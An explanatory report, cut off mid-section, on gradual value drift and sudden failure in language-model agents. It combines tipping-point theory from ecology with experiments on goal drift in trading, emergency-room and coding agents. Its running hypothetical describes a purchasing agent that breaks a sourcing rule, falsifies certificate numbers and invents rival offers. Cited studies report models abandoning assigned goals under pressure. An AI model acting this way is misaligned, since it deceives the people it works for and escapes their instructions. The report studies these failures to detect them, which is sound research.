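# Sudden failures after gradual value drift in simulated and language-model agents

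## What are value drift and sudden failure in an AI agent?

Value drift is a change over time in the priorities that guide how a person or machine acts. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term applies mainly to agents, which are programs that act repeatedly in an environment and receive the results of their actions. Today they are usually built around a language model. An agent may work for hours or weeks without a person checking each step, and the priorities it acts on at the end may differ from those it started with. Sudden failure is a change from acceptable to unacceptable behaviour that is short compared with the period of acceptable behaviour before it. Some researchers claim that drift can stay slow and look harmless for a long time, then end in a sudden failure, after which the agent violates rules or stops functioning.

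In a hypothetical example, a company that sells boxes uses an AI agent to buy its cardboard. The agent is instructed to prefer low-emission paper mills, even at a moderately higher price, and never to order from a mill without an emissions certificate. It places about twenty orders a day for several months. A run is one execution of such an agent from its starting state to its end, and the horizon is the length of the run.

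### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of its output into actions. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool here is any program, such as a database search or an order form, that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format.

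*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's programming agent, and the purchasing agent would go through the same steps. The software first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (usually called the system prompt), a list of the available tools and the day's message, such as "buy 40 tonnes". The model processes this prompt and produces either a final reply or a request for a tool, for instance to fetch that day's offers. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the prompt. The model then processes the whole longer prompt and produces its next request, perhaps an order. The loop ends when the model writes a reply instead of a request. The next day's message is added to the same prompt, after everything from the day before.

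The model must receive the whole text each time because it keeps nothing between calls. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) call language models natively stateless for this reason in *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in people and machines. Day 1 can affect day 40 only through the text that the model receives on day 40. That text is called the context. Every model has a maximum context length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

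After some weeks of offers and orders, the history no longer fits in the agent's context. A common remedy is compaction. Once the history passes a set length, the software replaces it with a much shorter version, and the agent continues from that. Anthropic's guide warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the context and load them when needed.

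### Where a change can be stored

If an agent behaves differently on day 40 than it did on day 1 under the same circumstances, the change must be stored somewhere. Liang and colleagues distinguish three places: the weights, the context and external memory. The weights are the numbers inside the neural network, which are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text the model is currently processing. External memory is whatever the agent or its software has saved in files or databases.

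Fixed weights do not mean fixed behaviour. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the action a at step t depends on the new input x, what the agent reads (R) from its memory M, and its current goals g. The rule π turns these into an action, and θ stands for the weights. In the second equation, the memory for the next step depends on the old memory, the input, the action just taken, the feedback o from the environment and any reward-like signal r. Each action therefore helps shape the memory used for later decisions, and the agent's actions can change even if θ and g stay constant, because M changes. Du writes that one bad entry can pollute the memory for many steps.

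Suppose that on day 12 a low-emission mill delivers late. The purchasing agent writes a note that the mill is unreliable and that a cheaper, dirtier mill is the safer choice for urgent orders. The next urgent order goes to the cheaper mill and arrives on time, so the agent writes a favourable note. By day 40 the file holds thirty such notes and the agent treats most orders as urgent, although the model's weights have not changed.

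Memory and context overlap in practice. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, points out that documents fetched from an outside store must enter the prompt, and so become part of the context, before the model can use them. The distinction still matters for undoing a change, because clearing the context leaves the notes in place. Clearing both returns an agent with fixed weights to its starting state, provided that the world around it is also as it was at the start. If the company has meanwhile trained the model further on its own order history, deleting the notes will not restore the old behaviour. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) covers systems of this sort, which modify their own weights, instructions or memory in response to experience.

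### Values, goals and drift

*Value Drift*, an entry on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, defines the term broadly as any change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in directions nobody intended. Experiments need a narrower definition: an agent's values drift when, over the course of a run, its choices reveal priorities that differ from those it started with.

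Goal drift is departure from a goal that somebody explicitly assigned. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time". Researchers test this form most often because they can compare the agent's behavior with a written goal. The purchasing agent shows goal drift if it gradually stops paying extra for low emissions. Its values can also drift in areas its instructions don't cover. Its prompt doesn't mention honesty in negotiation, so if it quotes rival offers accurately in March and invents them in June, its values have drifted even though it still pursues its assigned goal.

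"Drift" has no settled definition. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses "goal drift" for behaviour that diverges from what the system prompt specifies. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task, as when the purchasing agent spends a week rechecking certificates and buys no cardboard. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures value drift in simulated characters as the shift from a character's position in its first two conversations to its position over the whole history. The choice of baseline matters because an agent that disobeys its instructions by ignoring emissions from the first morning onward has drifted under the first definition but not under the third.

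All of these definitions need evidence about the agent's priorities, which nobody can simply look up in its files. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) holds that values become observable only when they are expressed in a specific context, and that a goal need not reveal the value behind it. An agent that buys from the cleanest mill may be weighing emissions, following an instruction, or picking the first mill in the list.

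An agent's choices are one kind of evidence about its priorities. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves aside whether a model is conscious, and it requires the model to carry out the task it picks. A choice is informative only when two desirable things conflict, as *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) also notes. An order from the cleanest cardboard mill shows something about how much weight the agent gives emissions if that mill charges 8 percent more, but not if it is also the cheapest. The highest surcharge the agent will pay is a usable measure of that priority. The comparison must hold circumstances constant, because if the market surcharge for clean cardboard doubles, orders will move to dirtier mills even though the agent's priorities haven't changed.

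Questionnaires are the other kind. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats a model's answers as indirect evidence of something unobservable, the way psychologists treat survey responses. Applying this method to models is questionable because, as *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) argues, the usual questionnaires presuppose a respondent with agency and coherent preferences. A model's answers can also differ from its choices. The purchasing agent may rate low emissions "very important" and order from the dirtiest mill on its list the same day. Mahajan and colleagues caution that the measured gap varies greatly with whether the model may reply "depends". Drift in a questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do.

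### What "sudden" can mean

"Sudden" can describe an abrupt change over time, a sharp difference between settings, or a jump created by the scoring method. Each requires different evidence, and the purchasing agent can produce any of the three.

A break in time is an abrupt change within a single run. Over sixty working days, the surcharge the agent will pay for clean cardboard falls from 10 percent to 7, which the company hardly notices. On day 61 the agent orders from an uncertified mill. From then on it places most of its orders with uncertified mills and enters invented certificate numbers in the records. Anyone reading through the order log can find where the behaviour changed.

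A jump between settings appears when runs that differ slightly in one condition end very differently. Suppose the company's engineers start fresh copies of the agent and vary only the discount that an uncertified mill offers. At a discount of 14 percent, 5 copies in 100 buy from it; at 15 percent, 90 do. No copy need have changed during its run, because the 90 may have bought from the uncertified mill from the start. Researchers often call such results tipping points, though strictly a tipping point also requires feedback that carries the system into a different lasting state. A jump between settings can become a break in time if the condition changes during a run. If the real discount rose gradually from 12 to 16 percent over a summer, the agent would switch mills within days. The market would have drifted, but the agent's priorities may have stayed constant.

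Scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. An auditor passes every week in which at least 80 percent of orders go to low-emission mills. The share starts at 90 percent and falls by one point a week. Weeks 1 to 11 pass, and every week from week 12 on, when the share reaches 79 percent, fails. The results switch abruptly from pass to fail even though the share falls steadily. Scoring the same orders on a finer scale removes this jump, but the false certificates of day 61 remain abrupt on any reasonable scale.

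Averages can also hide sudden failures. If 100 copies of an agent each fail overnight, one a day for 100 days, the number still behaving well falls by one a day, and the average shows a gradual decline. Researchers have to examine individual runs to see whether an agent fails suddenly over time.

### Values and competence

Long runs also produce failures of competence, in which the agent loses track of the situation. These differ from failures of values, in which the agent can do the task but acts on other priorities. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, accordingly treats goal drift separately from the decay of accuracy.

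Competence fails in several ways. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls it "state drift" when the current facts are in the context but the agent acts on an old version of them. For example, a mill lost its certificate last week and the message about it is in the context, but the agent still orders from the old list. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two further failures. In one, the intention is missing from later contexts. In the other, the intention is present but no longer connected to the object it concerns, as when the agent remembers the certificate rule but applies it to the wrong mill. Anthropic's guide adds that recall from the context weakens gradually as the text grows.

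A lost instruction is hard to tell apart from value drift. Du gives the example of a rule from day one, never to call a certain database directly, which survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third. If the certificate rule is lost this way, the purchasing agent will start ordering from uncertified mills, and its log will look exactly like that of an agent whose priorities have changed. Putting the rule back into the prompt helps to distinguish the two cases. If the agent then complies, it had probably lost the information. If it can correctly state the rule and the mill's status but still places the order, it is acting on other priorities. The test is imperfect because repeating the rule also emphasises it, which may be enough to make a drifted agent comply.

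### The claim and the evidence it needs

This report is about the claim that an agent's priorities can shift gradually over a long run while its behaviour stays acceptable, and that the accumulated shift can then cause the agent to suddenly break rules or collapse during the same run.

For the purchasing agent, the first supporting evidence would be order logs showing that the surcharge it accepts declines for weeks before the false certificates appear. This pattern should hold across many separate runs and more than one scoring method. If the drift causes the failure, copies that have drifted further should fail sooner, and copies whose notes the engineers restore to their day-1 state should fail later or never. The agent would also have to know the rule and the facts when it broke the rule.

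Several findings would count against the idea that gradual value drift leads to sudden failure. The surcharge might fall steadily to zero without a break, or agents might drift a long way over very long runs and never fail. Breaks might be just as common in copies that had not drifted. The failures might disappear once the engineers restored a lost instruction. Researchers would also need to rule out accidents that are equally likely every day. If the chance of failing (the hazard) is a constant 1 percent a day, the average copy works for about a hundred days before it fails. Its log then shows a long stretch of good behaviour that ends abruptly, even though nothing was building up inside the copy.

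## Why might slow change end in a sudden break?

A long record of good behaviour that ends abruptly can have at least four explanations. The agent may have had the same small chance of failing at every step. Its priorities may have shifted steadily past a point where its decisions change abruptly. Slowly growing pressure may have destroyed a stable pattern of behaviour, or a random shock may have pushed the agent out of a pattern that was still stable. The purchasing agent's order log could look the same in each case. The explanations differ in how failure times are distributed across many runs, whether good behaviour returns once the pressure is gone, and how the agent reacts to small disturbances. Much of the theory comes from ecology and climate science, including studies of collapsing fish stocks and abrupt warming.

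### Accidents at a constant rate

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking the certificate rule at each step, whatever it has done before. The probability that a run survives n steps is then 0.995ⁿ. About half of all runs fail by step 139, each with no earlier violation, and about 8 percent continue past step 500.

Under a constant hazard, a copy's chance of failing doesn't depend on its history. A copy that has survived 300 steps has the same even chance of failing within the next 139 as a new copy. Its notes just before the failure look no different from other copies' notes, and restoring them to their day-1 state doesn't delay the failure. After one uncertified order, the chance of another is still 0.5 percent, so a constant hazard doesn't explain why an agent that breaks the rule on day 61 would keep breaking it.

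A constant failure rate is a realistic baseline for AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits the results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, where failing any one fails the task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier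 mistakes. However, his data concern failures of competence and are not direct evidence about values.

Differences between runs make it harder to tell how the hazard changes over time. Suppose half of all copies have a hazard of 1 percent per step and the other half 0.1 percent. The hazard of the whole group starts at 0.55 percent and drops to about 0.23 percent by step 200, although no single copy has become safer, because the fragile copies tend to fail first. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this point to later analyses, including one by Ord himself, which had concluded that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on. The paper proves that success rates plotted against task length cannot establish this. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, hazards that rise within each task can produce the same curve as hazards that fall. Repeated runs of the same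 task narrow the possibilities, but this also requires assumptions.

Some experiments on agents already allow the hazard to change over time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, models the chance that an agent ends its episode at each of 20 steps, with a separate baseline for each step.

### A steady decline past a fixed threshold

Steady drift can cause a sudden break even without feedback. For example, the cheapest certified mill might charge 7 percent more than its uncertified rival, while the highest surcharge the agent will accept starts at 10 percent and falls by 0.05 percentage points a day. The certified mill then gets every order for sixty days and none from day 61. The agent's priorities move no faster on day 61 than on day 1, but its orders switch all at once because each must go to one mill or the other. This is a real change in behaviour,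 unlike the jump that an auditor creates by setting a pass mark.

Under this mechanism, failures cluster in time. Suppose that random daily influences with a standard deviation of 0.05 points add to the steady decline of 0.05 points a day. The variance of the crossing time is the distance to the threshold (3 points) times the daily variance, divided by the cube of the daily decline, which gives 3 × 0.05² / 0.05³ = 60. The copies fail on day 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 days. The hazard stays close to zero for weeks and then climbs steeply. If failures instead occurred at a constant rate with the same average time, the standard deviation would be about 60 days.

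The failure is easy to reverse. If the acceptable surcharge rises again from 6.9 to 7.1 percent, the certified orders resume at once, at the same threshold where they stopped. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a thesis on abrupt change in ecosystems, notes that a very strong response around a threshold can be fully reversible. Small disturbances also have the same effect whenever they occur. A late delivery that lowers the acceptable surcharge by 0.2 points brings the failure forward by four days, whether it happens on day 10 or day 50. Anyone tracking the acceptable surcharge could forecast the failure weeks ahead, but someone reading only the order log would see nothing wrong.

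### A stable state that disappears

The picture changes when behaviour reinforces itself. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the long-run states open to a system, which happens when some condition passes a critical value. A simple equation is enough to produce one:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, for instance how firmly the purchasing agent favours certified mills, with positive values good and negative ones bad. The left side is the speed at which x changes. The outside condition h falls as pressure grows, say because uncertified mills offer larger discounts. The term x is the feedback, which pushes a positive state further up and a negative one further down. The term −x³ stops this feedback from driving x ever further from zero.

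The system rests where the right side equals zero. With h = 0, that happens at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. The states at 1 and −1 are stable because the system returns to them after a small push. If it is pushed slightly away from 0, it keeps moving away. The point 0 is the boundary between two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to the good state and to the bad one.

As h falls, the good state slides down and the boundary moves up until they merge. This happens where the slope of the right side, 1 − 3x², is also zero, which gives x = 1/√3, or about 0.577, and h = −2/(3√3), or about −0.385. Below that value of h the good state no longer exists, and the system falls to the only resting state left, near x = −1.155. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. The slide from 1 to 0.577 covers 0.42 units, and half of it happens after h has passed −0.3. The fall that follows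 covers 1.73 units.

Returning h to zero does not restore the good state, because the bad state at −1 is also stable at h = 0. The system recovers only when h exceeds +0.385, where the bad state disappears. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Dakos illustrates it with shallow lakes. Underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow, so the lake tolerates a good deal of nutrient pollution. Past a critical load, the plants collapse and the water turns murky, and it stays murky even when the load drops back below that level.

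Hysteresis distinguishes a fold from a simple threshold. Failure times alone may not, because in both cases the hazard stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. For the purchasing agent, the engineers could gradually raise the uncertified mills' discount until the agent switches to them, then lower it again. With a simple threshold, the agent would switch back at the same discount, but with a fold it would switch back only at a much smaller discount, or after the engineers delete the notes that maintain the new pattern. If the agent keeps buying from the uncertified mills as the discount falls, that alone is weak evidence of a fold, because an agent that has lost the certificate rule from its context will also keep breaking it.

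The visible collapse can come some time after the system passes the fold. If h stops at −0.39, just past the critical value, the system takes more than 15 time units to fall from 0.577 to zero. Lade and Gross (2011), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions*, simulated a population under slowly rising mortality. The population passed its bifurcation at time 12.5 but did not start to collapse quickly until about 13.5. Removing the pressure during such a delay can still rescue the system. Similarly, an agent may still look well behaved after the stable state that kept it that way has disappeared.

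### Where an agent could get the feedback

The fold requires self-reinforcement. If the middle term of the equation becomes kx, where k is the strength of the feedback, the fold lies at h = −2(k/3)^(3/2) and exists only when k is greater than zero. When k is zero or negative, every value of h has a single resting state, and good behaviour changes gradually into bad, with no sudden drop. A fold in an AI agent therefore needs a feedback loop in which a kind of behaviour makes more of the same behaviour likely. Three parts of an agent could create such a loop, though the case for each here rests on how agents work, not on experimental results.

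One feedback loop could come from the agent's past actions, which stay in its context. If forty of the last fifty orders in the prompt went to uncertified mills, the model may continue the pattern as if it were company practice, and a summary that calls one of those mills "our usual supplier" would strengthen the effect. A long record of certified orders can likewise make another certified order more likely. This feedback would explain why an agent resists growing pressure for weeks and then suddenly gives in. An unchanged system prompt counteracts the loop because it gives the same instructions at every step, whatever the agent has done.

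Rewards could create a second feedback loop if the company trains the agent further on whichever of its orders scored best for price and punctuality. Uncertified orders tend to be cheap, so training makes them more common and they become a larger share of the next round's examples.

Agents may also copy one another. If ten purchasing agents read each other's notes, each one that switches to the uncertified mill adds to the evidence the others see. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), a review of sudden shifts in nature and society, describes many systems as networks of units that each tend to take the state of their neighbours. Its examples include people's attitudes. Researchers can look for a fold in a simulated community as they would in a single equation.

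The engineers could test whether a feedback loop makes the break sudden by cutting the loop while the pressure grows as before. They could hide the agent's past orders from it, freeze its weights, or stop it from reading other agents' notes. If the agent then declines smoothly, the loop probably caused the suddenness. If the agent still breaks at the same point, something else made the break sudden.

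### A shock that comes before the fold

A random shock can push a system out of its good state while that state still exists. At h = −0.2, about halfway to the fold, the good state of the cubic equation lies at 0.879 and the boundary at 0.209, so a shock sends the system to the bad state if it lowers x by more than 0.67. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this noise-induced tipping, to distinguish it from tipping caused by a bifurcation.

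The risk rises steeply as the system drifts toward the fold. The state x behaves like a ball in a valley, separated from the next valley by a hill. For moderate noise, the chance of escape per unit of time is roughly proportional to exp(−2ΔV/σ²), where ΔV is the height of the hill and σ is the strength of the noise. In the cubic equation, ΔV is 0.25 at h = 0 and 0.082 at h = −0.2. With σ = 0.2, the average wait for an escape falls from about 1.2 million time units to about 350. An agent that has drifted halfway to the fold could therefore be very likely to fail during a long run, even though it has not crossed a critical value and no particular shock was certain to occur.

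If the pressure stops growing, the hazard becomes constant, and the failure times look just like those of memoryless accidents. After a tipping failure, however, the system stays in the bad state until something pushes it back. An experimenter can also look for the boundary by giving copies of the agent shocks of increasing size. Copies stop recovering above a critical shock size if the failures come from noise-induced tipping, but not if they are memoryless accidents. If drift continues to lower the barrier, the hazard rises during the run, and copies that have drifted further fail sooner.

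The speed of a change can matter as well as its size. Ashwin and colleagues describe systems whose resting state never disappears but moves, with the system trailing behind it. If the resting state moves too fast, the system falls out of its basin of attraction. In one of their examples, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ with λ growing at a steady rate r, a system that starts near its resting state tips once r exceeds μ, with no noise and no bifurcation in the underlying system. The company could test the purchasing agent for this by loosening its sourcing rules by the same total amount over a week for some copies and over six months for others. If only the one-week copies break, the speed of the change caused the failure.

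### Critical slowing down

A fold should be detectable before the system reaches it. As the good state approaches the boundary, the force that restores the system after a small push becomes weaker, and at the fold it reaches zero. Scheffer and colleagues describe this effect, called critical slowing down, and propose using it as a warning. The most direct method is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Where that isn't possible, natural fluctuations may serve instead.

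Their argument treats the fluctuations as a chain of small shocks with partial recovery in between. If yₙ is the system's distance from its resting state just after shock n, then

yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + s·eₙ

where eₙ is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and s sets the size of the shocks. The factor a is the part of the old disturbance that remains when the next shock arrives. It equals e^(−rΔt), with r for the recovery rate and Δt for the time between shocks, and it is also the correlation between one observation and the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation). The variance of y is s²/(1 − a²). When r falls towards zero, a rises towards 1 and the variance grows without limit. In plain terms, each disturbance is still there when the next one comes, so the state resembles its recent past more closely and wanders further from its average.

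For the cubic equation, with one shock per time unit, the numbers are these:

| h | Good state | Boundary | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance (in units of s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| −0.20 | 0.879 | 0.209 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| −0.30 | 0.786 | 0.339 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.22 |
| −0.38 | 0.630 | 0.523 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 3.17 |

The variance is a weak warning sign until the fold is near. At h = −0.3, with more than three quarters of the pressure applied, it has grown by only a fifth, which would be hard to detect in a short record. By then the recovery rate has fallen by more than half.

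Scheffer and colleagues give an example from a simulated fish population under harvesting. With light harvesting, the standard deviation of the population was 0.016 and the correlation between successive observations was 0.76. Close to collapse, these rose to 0.091 and 0.90. Living systems can behave the same way. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a review of where the method works and fails, cites laboratory experiments on yeast and cyanobacteria in which recovery slowed as the population neared its fold. In both cases, the researchers already had good reason to expect a fold.

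Recovery should not slow before failure if the cause is a simple threshold without feedback, or accidents that occur at a constant rate. So in principle, a gradual rise in recovery time before failure would favour the fold.

### Where the warning signs fail

A system can slow down without breaking afterwards. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) point out that slowing down occurs more broadly in situations where a system becomes more sensitive to disturbance, including smooth and reversible transitions. If the purchasing agent took longer and longer to return to its usual mills after a late delivery, its habits would have become less firm, but it might then shift gradually towards the cheaper mills without a sudden break.

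A system can also break without slowing down first. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system*, a 2020 review of methods for studying the climate, reports that noise-induced transitions show none of the usual warning signals. Boettiger and colleagues describe other breaks without these signals, including those caused by a sudden outside force and by certain bifurcations in chaotic systems. In one model of prey under growing predation, the variance of the prey population falls before the collapse. In another model, with juveniles, adults and predators, the signals appear only among the juveniles, and only when random disturbances affect the juveniles alone. Similarly, someone who monitors an agent's surcharge could miss a loss of stability that appears only in how the agent writes its notes.

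Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a sudden break, which an observer watching only for slowing down would take as a sign of growing stability. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) considers a valley that becomes narrower while the hill beside it keeps its height. The steeper sides pull the system back faster, so both variance and autocorrelation fall. The edge is also closer, so shocks carry the system over it sooner. Narrowing the valley by a factor of k has the same effect on the risk of escape as speeding up time by k². In 5,000 simulated trials of a population losing its territory, variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half, and every population had collapsed by time 871.

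A stricter test did not confirm a promising warning signal for epileptic seizures. Scheffer and colleagues had offered seizures as an example, citing a recording in which the variance of the brain's electrical activity rose minutes before an attack. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, examined 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds and compared the hours before seizures with the rest of each recording. They repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times per patient to see how often a difference would appear by chance.

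Only about one recording site in seven passed this test, and most of those showed signs of speeding up. Signs of slowing down remained in two or three patients, at 1 to 2 percent of their sites. Both measures also rose and fell at times far from any seizure, with a strong daily rhythm. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that noise or the speed of change may trigger seizures instead. Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*. *Active probing to highlight approaching transitions to ictal states*, a study of simulated brain tissue, describes the evidence on how seizures begin as conflicting.

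The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. A researcher who examines only failed runs may find that variance rose before many of the failures, but it may rise just as often in runs that never failed. Boettiger and colleagues warn that trends in these statistics can appear by coincidence before a collapse caused purely by chance. Runs that stayed good are therefore a necessary comparison, as the seizure-free hours were for the brain recordings.

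Engineers can copy agents, unlike brains or lakes. They could save the purchasing agent's full state on days 10, 30 and 50, start a hundred copies from each, and give every copy the same misleading note praising an uncertified mill. If the copies from day 50 take much longer to return to their former surcharge than those from day 10, the agent is losing stability. If all three groups recover equally fast and the agent still breaks on day 61, a gradual approach to a fold becomes an unlikely explanation, and a random shock or an accident becomes more likely.

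## How far do an agent's goals and values drift over a long task or conversation?

Researchers have measured drift in single agents mostly over tens of steps or conversation turns. Their results range from no drift to complete abandonment of the assigned goal. The model's weights stay fixed in every experiment in this section, so any change must come from the context or from saved notes. How drift develops over time is harder to establish than how large it is, because most studies publish averages, which can hide sudden switches in individual runs.

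### A trading agent under pressure

Arike and colleagues had a language model manage the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt gives the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, looks up the companies' emissions with a tool, and buys and sells stocks. The polluting companies grow much faster than the clean ones, so investing for profit conflicts with minimising emissions.

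For 30 steps the agent also receives messages that favour the competing goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns or an article about a rival that dropped its environmental rules and prospered. No message tells the agent to change its goal. But once the agent has bought the wrong stocks, it starts to receive articles that praise the new strategy, so the environment contains a feedback loop in which drift brings encouragement to drift further.

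The score for drift through action is

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the difference is negative

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent has invested in line with its goal, and the baseline is a run without pressure. If an agent invests 80 percent correctly in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, its score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each condition with 20 random seeds on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

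All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. It is unclear whether the models favored low emissions over profit or the environmental messages were more persuasive. A stronger prompt describing the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

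These scores give little evidence about whether any run failed suddenly, because the score at each step counts all the money available since the start and so responds slowly. Suppose an agent has the same budget at every step and a flawless baseline. If it invests correctly for 15 steps and then puts everything into the wrong stocks, its score is 0 at step 15, 0.25 at step 20 and 0.5 at step 30, which looks like gradual drift. Setting negative differences to zero also makes noise look like a small amount of drift. If the test and baseline runs differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would still be about 0.04.

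### Returning to the original goal

Arike and colleagues also tested whether an agent can pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one. They told it to maximise profit until the fund reached 5 billion dollars, then to invest only for low emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The agent had to check for itself whether the fund had reached the target. For this setup, they added a score for drift through inaction, which measures how much larger a share of the portfolio is still in polluting stocks at the end than in the baseline.

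Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs. After 64 steps of profit-seeking, which produced more than 90,000 tokens of history, its only failure was not selling a few old holdings in the hardest condition. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. In general, the agents drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, mostly bought clean stocks again but kept many of the polluting ones. The purchasing agent would drift in a similar way if it placed every new order with a certified mill but never cancelled a standing order with an uncertified one.

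All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. This compares separate runs with different phase lengths, and the agents were tested only after the phase had ended. Some of the drift may be a failure of competence, since an agent that doesn't notice that the target has been reached will keep buying polluters. When agents under added pressure were asked at the end to state their goal, GPT-4o mini named a misaligned one in a large majority of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A wrong answer could mean either that the agent's priorities have changed or that it has lost track of which phase it is in.

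### The influence of past actions

Having the instructions far back in the text explains little of the drift on its own. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower for almost every model and score.

The researchers then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst. This suggests the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. In a third test, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet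 took over GPT-4o mini's history, it bought the wrong stocks for the first time.

*Inherited Goal Drift*, published in March 2026, follows up on this last result with newer models. It scored each step by what the portfolio contained at that moment, so an agent's score could return to zero. With 10 seeds per condition and a strong prompt, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near zero for all 30 steps of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

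The results changed when the newer models inherited 30 steps of history from a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted. Over the next 10 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before acting, resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. This supports the idea that past actions in the context can sustain bad behaviour. However, all the models inherited the same run, so the 10 seeds show only how much continuations of that run vary. The models might respond differently to another history.

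Some of the apparent drift came from the wording of the instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to return fully to the goal until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Resistance to drift was largely unrelated to how well a model obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted it. Qwen3-235B was better than most models at obeying the system prompt in such cases, yet it readily inherited drift.

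Another test from the same work suggests a more abrupt pattern. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. Over the next 10 steps, models almost always followed one goal or the other completely, so an average score of 0.5 would usually mean that half the runs had switched. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently stayed with the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Because the switch followed a new instruction, it is not evidence that slow drift had built up beforehand.

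The effect of an inherited history also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Scores fluctuated more than in the trading task, but most models recovered well from a drifted history. The researchers ran only five seeds per condition for the emergency room task. They suggest that sorting a queue may leave less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio.

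### Programming agents with instructions against security or privacy

The clearest rise in drift over time comes from an experiment on programming agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One setup told the agent to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure, and another told it to export user records without anonymising them. The code contained comments against the instruction, from a colleague's friendly suggestions to warnings about legal penalties. The researchers also ran the reverse cases, such as an instruction to protect privacy with comments in favour of usefulness, and versions without comments. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with 10 runs per condition.

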